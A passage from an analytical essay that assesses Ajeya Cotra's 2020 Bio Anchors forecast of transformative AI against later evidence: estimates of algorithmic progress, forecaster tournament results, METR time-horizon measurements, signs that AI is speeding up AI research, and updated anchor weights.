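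Some algorithms help more as training runs grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models and removed one improvement at a time. Together, the improvements they tested produced a 7.9x gain, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total was less than 100x.

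Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs across a range of sizes: the LSTM, which was standard for language before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this widening gap to about 1e22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, they estimated that the switch to Transformers improved efficiency by 352x, a better balance between model size and training data by another 3.7x, and everything else by 2.6x. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest LSTM.

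The measured rate of algorithmic progress may depend on which old algorithm is used for comparison. By one estimate, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77x at 2017 levels of compute to more than 350x at 2023 levels because developers built larger models, without any new invention. This growth counts as rapid algorithmic progress if the baseline is an LSTM, but as none if it is a Transformer.

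A test of Cotra's forecast should start from 2020, because she stated her compute requirement for 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the 352x gain should be excluded. The other gains that Gundlach and colleagues count come to less than 10x, and part of that also predates 2020. Cotra's rate gives 2.3x for the three years to 2023. On this accounting, her forecast was too low by at most a factor of four in 2023, not counting improvements in data and post-training.

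It also means that physical compute and algorithmic gain, which Cotra multiplied together in her formula, aren't independent. If part of the gain appears only at larger scales, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow. If so, they might have found different improvements in a world with less compute.

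**Better data.** Training on better text also lowers the compute needed to reach a given performance, so it counts as algorithmic progress in Cotra's formula. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to measure its share. They picked public training recipes and public text collections to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching to the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two separate factors would give. The combined reduction is equivalent to 1.57x a year, slower than Hernandez and Brown's rate for images.

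Patel and Han give several reasons why this is too low for the most advanced models. Their runs were tens of thousands of times smaller than GPT-3's, too small for some improvements to help. They also left out synthetic data, text written by experts, and all post-training.

Matching last year's best model is easier than building a better one, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability for 3% of the compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured how quickly the minimum compute needed for a given capability has fallen. One weighting of the capability levels gives the title's 60× a year, while the median across levels is 16× a year.

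Distilled models are a poor test of Cotra's forecast, because she was forecasting the first training run that could produce transformative AI, and the developer of that run would have no transformative model to distill from. Distillation matters a great deal for how soon competitors could follow.

The 2024 estimate deliberately excludes post-training, so it misses the roughly tenfold reduction in pretraining compute that Epoch attributes to the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Spread over five years, a tenfold gain is a factor of 1.6 a year, which would raise the estimate from 3x a year to 4.8x and the five-year total to about 2,400x. The tenfold figure somewhat overstates the gain, because reasoning models also use much more compute each time they answer a question.

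*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measure of capability. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the method behind Epoch's Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

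The estimate separates algorithms from compute using three families of Llama models from Meta. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds when algorithms stay the same. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

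This division is the weak point, because each family has only four models. The Llama 2 family gives 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x, a difference Ho and colleagues couldn't explain. Their full range is 1x to 50x.

### The miss under low and high estimates

The table applies each central estimate to the five years from 2020 to 2025 and compares the result with the 4x implied by a halving time of two and a half years. It includes two overall guesses. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, finds that most measurements at fixed performance give 2.5x to 3.5x a year but settles on 6.3x, believing that software accounts for 55% of recent progress. Anson Ho guesses 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

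| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate | Gain over five years | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small runs, public recipes and data | 1.57x | 9.5x | 2.4x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining, compared with LSTMs | 2.1x | 41x | 10x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, text prediction | 3x | 243x | 61x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, no distilled models | 6x | 7,800x | 1,900x |
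| Eli | overall guess | 6.3x | 9,900x | 2,500x |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | overall guess, with post-training | 10x | 100,000x | 25,000x |
| Scher, median | catching up with earlier models | 16x | 1,000,000x | 260,000x |

Cotra's forecast was too low under every estimate, but the error ranges from a factor of 2.4 to 260,000. The range is so wide because even small differences in the yearly rate compound over five years. The claim that she missed by two orders of magnitude relies on only one row of this table.

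The rates at the bottom are hard to believe for the whole period. If algorithms had improved 10x a year, a developer could have matched GPT-3 by 2025 with about 3e18 FLOP. Patel and Han trained models with about that much compute on good public data from 2025. Their overall gain of 15x would make such a run equivalent to a 2019 run of about 5e19 FLOP, roughly 6,000 times less than GPT-3 used. If 10x is right, nearly all of the gain must come from things their experiment couldn't capture, such as post-training, private data and effects that appear only at scale.

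Anson Ho has similar doubts about his own guess of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs don't look that different. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about the same training compute and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests 2x to 5x a year.

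This evidence better fits a rate of about 3x for pretraining, and perhaps 5x or 6x with post-training included. The error in Cotra's forecast would then be between 60x and 2,000x. The lower end is the fairer test of what she was trying to forecast in 2020, when pretraining took nearly all the compute. For the capability of the models developers built, the upper end is more relevant.

Algorithmic progress also seems to have sped up during the period. On the benchmark scale, the most capable models improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. If their training compute grew 5x a year throughout, it contributed about 0.27 units a year. The remainder implies algorithmic progress of only about 1.6x a year before April 2024 and 12x afterwards. This calculation is crude. With the other Llama families, the earlier rate could be anywhere from 1.2x to 3.8x, and many leading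 models after GPT-4 used much less compute than the 5x trend, which would make the later rate even higher. But the calculation suggests that much of Cotra's error built up after April 2024, starting several months before the first reasoning models came out.

Progress may have sped up again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also measures capability, which depends on compute as well as algorithms, so it can't go into the table.

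### The source and the adjustment

Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the error came from the forecast's source. Matching AlexNet, he says, was an easy task on which researchers had already found the obvious improvements, whereas pushing the frontier of AI is hard and leaves much more room for improvement. Cotra had reasoned the opposite way, expecting faster progress on narrow benchmarks than towards transformative AI.

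He is right that the AlexNet rate was too slow for frontier language models, but the difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain why. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target on the same photographs, the 92.9% accuracy of a later network, ResNet-50, and found a similar rate of progress. A separate study of computer vision by Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many networks instead of tracking one old target. It found a halving time of nine months, nearly as short as the 8.4 months for language. Much of the gap therefore comes from how the two groups measured progress, not from slow progress in image classification.

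Scale may explain some of what Alexander attributes to difficulty. An old target takes little compute to reach, so a test that holds performance at AlexNet's level can't detect improvements that help only in large training runs. Patel and Han's low rate for small language models fits this explanation. The Hernandez and Brown paper also gave reason for caution, since it reported faster gains in machine translation and in the games Go and Dota.

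The error splits fairly cleanly between the source and the adjustment. Against the usual 3x a year, the five-year gains are:

| Assumption | Gain over five years | Factor added |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, halving every 2.5 years | 4x | |
| Hernandez and Brown, every 16 months | 13.5x | 3.4x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, every 9 months | 102x | 7.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, 3x a year | 243x | 2.4x |

Cotra's own adjustment accounts for a factor of 3.4 in the error, and her choice of source accounts for the remaining factor of 18. In orders of magnitude, about 30% of the error came from the adjustment and 70% from the source. Most of the source's share comes from the difference between two ways of measuring progress in computer vision, and moving from images to language adds relatively little. She could hardly have avoided the computer vision part in 2020, because the study by Erdil and Besiroglu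 came out two years later.

How much of the error came from Hernandez and Brown's rate, and how much from Cotra's lowering of it, depends on which estimate of actual progress is used. Under the 6x estimate, the share from Hernandez and Brown's rate rises to 84%. Under Patel and Han's 1.57x, Hernandez and Brown's rate was slightly too fast, so Cotra was right to lower it but lowered it too far.

Her reason for the adjustment has not held up well so far. If narrow benchmarks overstated progress, a broad measure should show slower gains than a single test, but the scale built from 38 benchmarks gives a higher central estimate than text prediction does. Even the broad scale doesn't measure transformative tasks, and developers can tune models to score well on benchmarks. Anson Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models carry over some of what they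 learn to other work. With an unadjusted halving time of 16 months, Cotra's forecast would have been closer to every estimate in the table, including the lowest.

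## What did the models imply AI could do by 2025, and what could it do?

Cotra's model predicts almost nothing about AI that falls short of transformative. It estimates when developers will be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI, but not what their models can do before then. Looking back in 2022, she wrote that she had been "pretty unsure what the framework would imply for very-near-term progress". Her method compares AI with brains, and she illustrated how hard it is to predict specific abilities that way by asking how well a mouse could write code if people had spent millennia breeding mice for it.

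The model implied that transformative AI was unlikely by 2025, since in 2020 Cotra gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by around 2032. That was correct, but few people expected transformative AI by 2025. Her report and her 2022 reassessment also contain more specific expectations. She doubted that anyone would soon find a cheap way to train models that learn new skills efficiently, and she thought models trained on short tasks could do a lot of useful work. In 2022 she was surprised that companies were not making more commercial use of language models. Davidson came closer to forecasting ability by linking effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate.

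### Cotra's expectations

Cotra used "efficient learning" to mean mastering something that takes a person a long time, such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics, with about as much practice as a person needs. She expected training a model to do this to take a lot of compute, because each training example would be a whole episode of learning. In 2022 she judged that nobody had found a way to do it with less. A model would have met her standard if it practised on many video games and then learned an unfamiliar one in a few hours, or if it handled language well after reading only as many words as a person sees in a lifetime.

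The progress of 2025 came largely from reinforcement learning instead. Developers used far more compute on it than before, mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning improves skill through more practice, so Cotra's expectation seems to have held. But it was a fairly safe expectation, because it gave no date and no figure for "cheap".

She was also right about short tasks. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, which gives them feedback about once per second of subjective time, and customers now pay a great deal to use them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, or 15-fold over the two years. Reinforcement learning makes her success here a little less clear, because a model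 that works through a long problem before it gets any reward is no longer training on a short task.

The slow commercial use that surprised her in 2022 turned out to be a poor guide to sales in 2025. When a reader asked which products she had expected to see, she mentioned assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that people liked better than OpenAI's Codex. She took their absence as a reason to expect transformative AI somewhat later. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, and revenue growth has sped up since, to an annualised 8x in early 2026 by Todd's count.

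### What forecasters without a compute model expected

Cotra said she would probably have deferred to superforecasters on particular near-term achievements. Their forecasts are therefore the closest substitute for short-run forecasts from her model, and they also show what people expected without such a model.

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

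| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

It is fairer to count the four results as one large surprise than as four, because a better language model tends to do better on all of these tests. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at 1 in 500. MATH and MMLU had already produced the biggest surprises in an earlier set of forecasts, which Cotra cited in 2022 as a reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

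The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But individual participants did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median forecast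 perhaps beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

This is mildly encouraging for Cotra, who forecast inputs mostly by extending trends. The superforecasters had also greatly underestimated the cost of the largest training run of 2024, so their forecasts were too low for both AI's inputs and its capabilities. Cotra's forecast of training compute was close, but she had no way to convert 4e26 FLOP into a score on MATH.

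Participants' accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to their views on long-run risk. Good short-run forecasts, including Cotra's, may likewise be weak evidence that a forecast for 2050 is accurate. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

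### How long a task could AI complete?

Scores on exam questions are hard to relate to Davidson's model, which is about work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure that comes closer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers rate a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. (This is unrelated to Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes how a model trains.)

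METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If b were 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete a four-hour task one time in five.

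In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows leading models of 2025, with the first version of GPT-4 for comparison. METR corrected a mistake in its statistics in March 2026, so its later figures differ somewhat.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
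| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration depends on the choice of tasks, because METR's older set of 170 tasks gives 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year and 185 for 2024. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was a real possibility because developers were doing so much reinforcement learning, but he found progress only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

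The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and finds that difficulty barely increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

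The models of 2024 and 2025 fit this pattern. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes to an hour, doubling roughly every 80 days. Over the next nine months, to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled roughly every 115 days. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rate, but some of the fast growth since 2024 probably came from crossing the easy stretch.

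The growth rate is still more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% just because METR moved to the new set of tasks.

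Training compute was a weak guide to these results in 2025. Grok 4, the year's largest known run, had a horizon of 109 minutes on the older tasks, while GPT-5, with about a fifth of the compute, had one of 138 minutes. The intervals overlap so much that Grok 4's horizon could actually be the longer one, but the comparison shows no sign of a fivefold difference in compute.

Horizons kept growing in 2026, faster than Cotra expected. In January she extrapolated the long-run trend to just under 20 hours by the end of the year and raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. She wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by early March, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR now warns that this set of tasks can't reliably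 measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra had thought likely.

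### From task length to the share of work

Davidson's share counts all the tasks that AI could automate, whether or not it has done so yet. Estimating the share from revenue gives too low a figure because it leaves out work that AI could do but nobody has yet bought, while estimating it from time horizons probably gives a figure that is too high.

METR lists several reasons for caution. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The human times come from people as new to the project as a recent hire, and someone who knows it well would be faster. AI did worse on messier tasks, and it scored substantially lower when people judged the whole work instead of running automatic tests. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but from very different levels.

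A 50% success rate also falls short of automation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could profitably give GPT-5 the tasks it always completes if someone could identify them in advance.

The gap between test results and usable work persisted into late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

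Davidson's model implied that AI in 2025 could do well under a fifth of cognitive work. His best guess is that automating 20% of cognitive work takes 1e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. After three years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is equivalent to 1.4e28 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, about 7,000 times too little. Even progress of 10x a year would leave it 200 times short. No evidence from 2025 contradicts the model, but nobody has measured the share of cognitive work AI could do, so we can't tell whether it was 2% or 12%.

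That uncertainty also makes it unclear whether the investment boom was the "wake-up" in Davidson's model happening early. The wake-up requires AI that can already automate 6% of tasks.

### Did AI speed up programmers and researchers?

Automation should show first in programming and AI research, and Davidson's feedback loop depends on them. In the best-known measurement from 2025, a METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that when METR tried to follow this up, many developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they refused to do the tasks without it, which left METR without a sound comparison group. METR considers the data too compromised for a reliable result, although some posts have since quoted an 18% speed-up from this work.

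Surveys are also weak evidence, because developers in the trial misjudged their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence. METR cited the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research on how badly people calibrate such answers.

Counts of finished code avoid that problem, but the new code may be worse or less concise than the old. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated what this would mean for research as a whole, of which coding is only a part. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). Some of his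 colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality.

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment, for which METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. So there is little sign that AI was making AI research much faster for most of 2020 to 2025.

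If capabilities really are improving twice as fast, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the 2x:

- Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to make up the difference.
- Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.
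- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

She calls the result very uncertain. It is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report informally, although that figure is again based on people judging their own speed.

A tenfold increase would be hard to reconcile with Davidson's best guesses. In his simplified example, automating half the tasks raises output at most eightfold. More generally, automating a share f of the tasks raises output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f)³, so a tenfold increase requires automating about 54% of them. In his model, even the largest known training run of 2026 is too small to automate 20% of all cognitive tasks. Adjusted to 2022 algorithms, the run falls short by a factor of about 1,200 if algorithms improve 3x a year, or ten if they improve 10x a year.

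The two can be reconciled, because AI can speed up a task without taking it over, which the example ignores, and AI research may be much easier to automate than the average cognitive task. AI also does some parts of that research badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations in its November tests, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

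The models' forecasts for 2025 were mostly too vague to test. Cotra's model made no prediction that the year's results could contradict, and Davidson's gave a share of tasks that nobody could measure. The argument that capabilities exceeded the forecasts depends on evidence from 2026, particularly about AI research, where the key evidence is one company's heavily redacted data. That evidence surprised people who follow the field closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised, and that it is improving faster too.

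## Has progress since 2020 ruled out any of the biological anchors?

Progress since 2020 has ruled out none of Cotra's six anchors, though the lifetime anchor has lost a lot of its weight. Nobody has trained transformative AI, so we can't measure its compute requirement directly and can only test estimates by elimination. Once developers have used a given amount of effective compute without producing transformative AI, the requirement is probably higher than that. By the end of 2025, this had eliminated roughly 4% to 11% of the probability in Cotra's distribution.

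### Where the six figures come from

For four of the anchors, Cotra used one formula:

*training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of horizons*

Subjective seconds measure data by how long a person would need to take it in. Effective horizon length is how many subjective seconds of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. The number of horizons is how many of these stretches of data training requires. Cotra estimated it at about 1,700 × P^0.8 for a model with P parameters.

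Her worked example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guessed that it would need 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, somewhat less than a mouse's brain, and that each piece of feedback would take an hour of play. Training would then take about 6e10 hours of play, which requires 1e11 × 3,600 × 6e10, or about 2e25 FLOP. This would have cost $200 million in 2020.

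For transformative AI, ten times the brain's rate comes to 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. The medians below are for 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Derivation | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e15 FLOP per second for 32 years, times about 1,000, then times about ten | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-like model, feedback every second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5e8 parameters, feedback every 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
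| Medium horizon | brain-like model, feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-like model, feedback about once a year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e25 FLOP per second in all nervous systems, for 1e16 seconds | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | requirement higher than evolution's | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor includes a factor of 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. With this factor, the anchor's median is 1e27 FLOP, which rose to 1e28 when Cotra discounted amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as the default but thought that shortcuts, such as having people reward promising intermediate steps, would probably shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, so the medium-horizon anchor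 has the largest weight.

### Removing the probability already passed

The largest known run of 2025 used about 5e26 FLOP. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, that is equivalent to 2e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is below the median of every anchor. If algorithms instead improved 3x a year, the gain since 2020 would be about 240-fold and the run would be equivalent to 1.2e29 FLOP. That is above the lifetime anchor's median but about 80 times below the short-horizon anchor's.

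Each anchor is a wide distribution, so part of it can lie below these figures even when its median is higher. Cotra's report plots the distributions but doesn't tabulate them, so the shares in the next table are approximate. They come from fitting bell curves to her medians and the few percentages she gives. The last column applies the update for 1.2e29 FLOP.

| Anchor | Weight in 2020 | Share below 2e27 | Share below 1.2e29 | Updated weight |
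|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 33% | 60% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 9% | 25% | 17% |
| Genome | 10% | under 1% | 3% | 11% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2% | 7% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | under 1% | 1% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | under 1% | 2% | 11% |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| All | 100% | 4% | 11% | 100% |

The update takes three steps, shown here for the short-horizon anchor:

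1. Remove the part already passed. The anchor had 20% of the probability and keeps three quarters of it, or 15%.
2. Add up what is left across all the rows, which is 89%.
3. Divide by that total so that the weights again sum to 100%. The anchor ends up with 15/89, or 17%.

Cotra's published forecast gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, when her inputs put effective compute at around 1e29 FLOP. As a rough check, this suggests that a total of 11% may be slightly high.

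Removing the low end raises the median requirement from 1e35 to about 7e35 FLOP. Faster algorithmic progress than Cotra expected still makes the forecast earlier, but the lack of transformative AI so far delays it slightly. With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, developers would cover the sevenfold increase in about nine months.

The result is more sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. At 10x a year, the highest of the overall guesses, the 2025 run would be equivalent to 5e31 FLOP. That is above the short-horizon median and would rule out about a quarter of Cotra's probability.

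Cotra had already made a similar update in 2020. She gave no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, the compute used for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and discounted those between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with the discount shrinking as the requirement rose. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million, so she argued that some rich company would probably have paid for a somewhat larger run if it could produce something as valuable as transformative AI. This update removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

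The same argument now covers a smaller range above the largest training run. OpenAI's entire compute spending in 2024 was about 14 times the cost of training Grok 4, so companies have chosen not to use perhaps one more order of magnitude of compute. In 2020, Cotra allowed for four orders of magnitude.

### Why elimination is weak evidence

The two estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of 60. The improvement rate of 3x a year comes from text prediction, and nobody has measured how much of that improvement carries over to a transformative task. If most of it doesn't, the lower estimate is closer and the test rules out very little.

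Cotra's definition of the requirement also gives researchers about two to five years to work out how to use the compute. By the end of 2025, they had had Grok 4's level of compute for only months. The largest run they had had for at least two years was about the size of GPT-4, equivalent to roughly 2e26 FLOP at 3x a year. That is within the range she had already discounted in 2020, so on a strict reading the record up to 2025 rules out almost nothing new.

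Developers may also have had enough compute but used it for the wrong training. Karnofsky points out that, besides compute, they need a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the key task, which might prove prohibitively difficult. For example, GPT-4 used about as much compute as Cotra calculated for a model that picks up new video games quickly, but OpenAI used it mostly to train the model to predict text, so GPT-4's failure to pick up games quickly doesn't show that 2e25 FLOP was too little.

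### Two meanings of "horizon"

Cotra's effective horizon length and METR's time horizon are both measured in units of time, and people often mix them up. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* uses Cotra's definition to help explain METR's graph and mentions only in a footnote that the definitions differ.

Effective horizon length describes how a model trains, while METR's time horizon describes what the finished model can do. One can be much longer than the other. Cotra notes that a game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because quick tactical skill made up for mediocre strategy. Language models likewise get most of their feedback about once a second, yet GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3.6 hours. (Reinforcement learning probably made GPT-5's effective horizon longer than a second, but nobody has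 published a figure.)

A model that is never trained on long tasks may be bad at them. But good results on long tasks after training on short ones are evidence that feedback over short periods is enough, which makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

### Is the "seconds" anchor ruled out?

Alexander argues the opposite in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He writes that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours. This treats METR's measure, which is how long tasks take people, as if it were Cotra's. According to the short-horizon anchor, about 1e31 FLOP of training with quick feedback would produce transformative AI. Such a run would count against the anchor if it produced nothing transformative, but even assuming growth of 3x a year, the largest run of 2025 was about 80 times too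 small.

He also thinks AI is unlikely to need to complete tasks that take years, since people can split most projects into shorter pieces and many employees at AI companies probably stay for less than a year. That argument is reasonable, but it bears on Cotra's horizon only indirectly, because it depends on whether developers can train a model on the shorter pieces.

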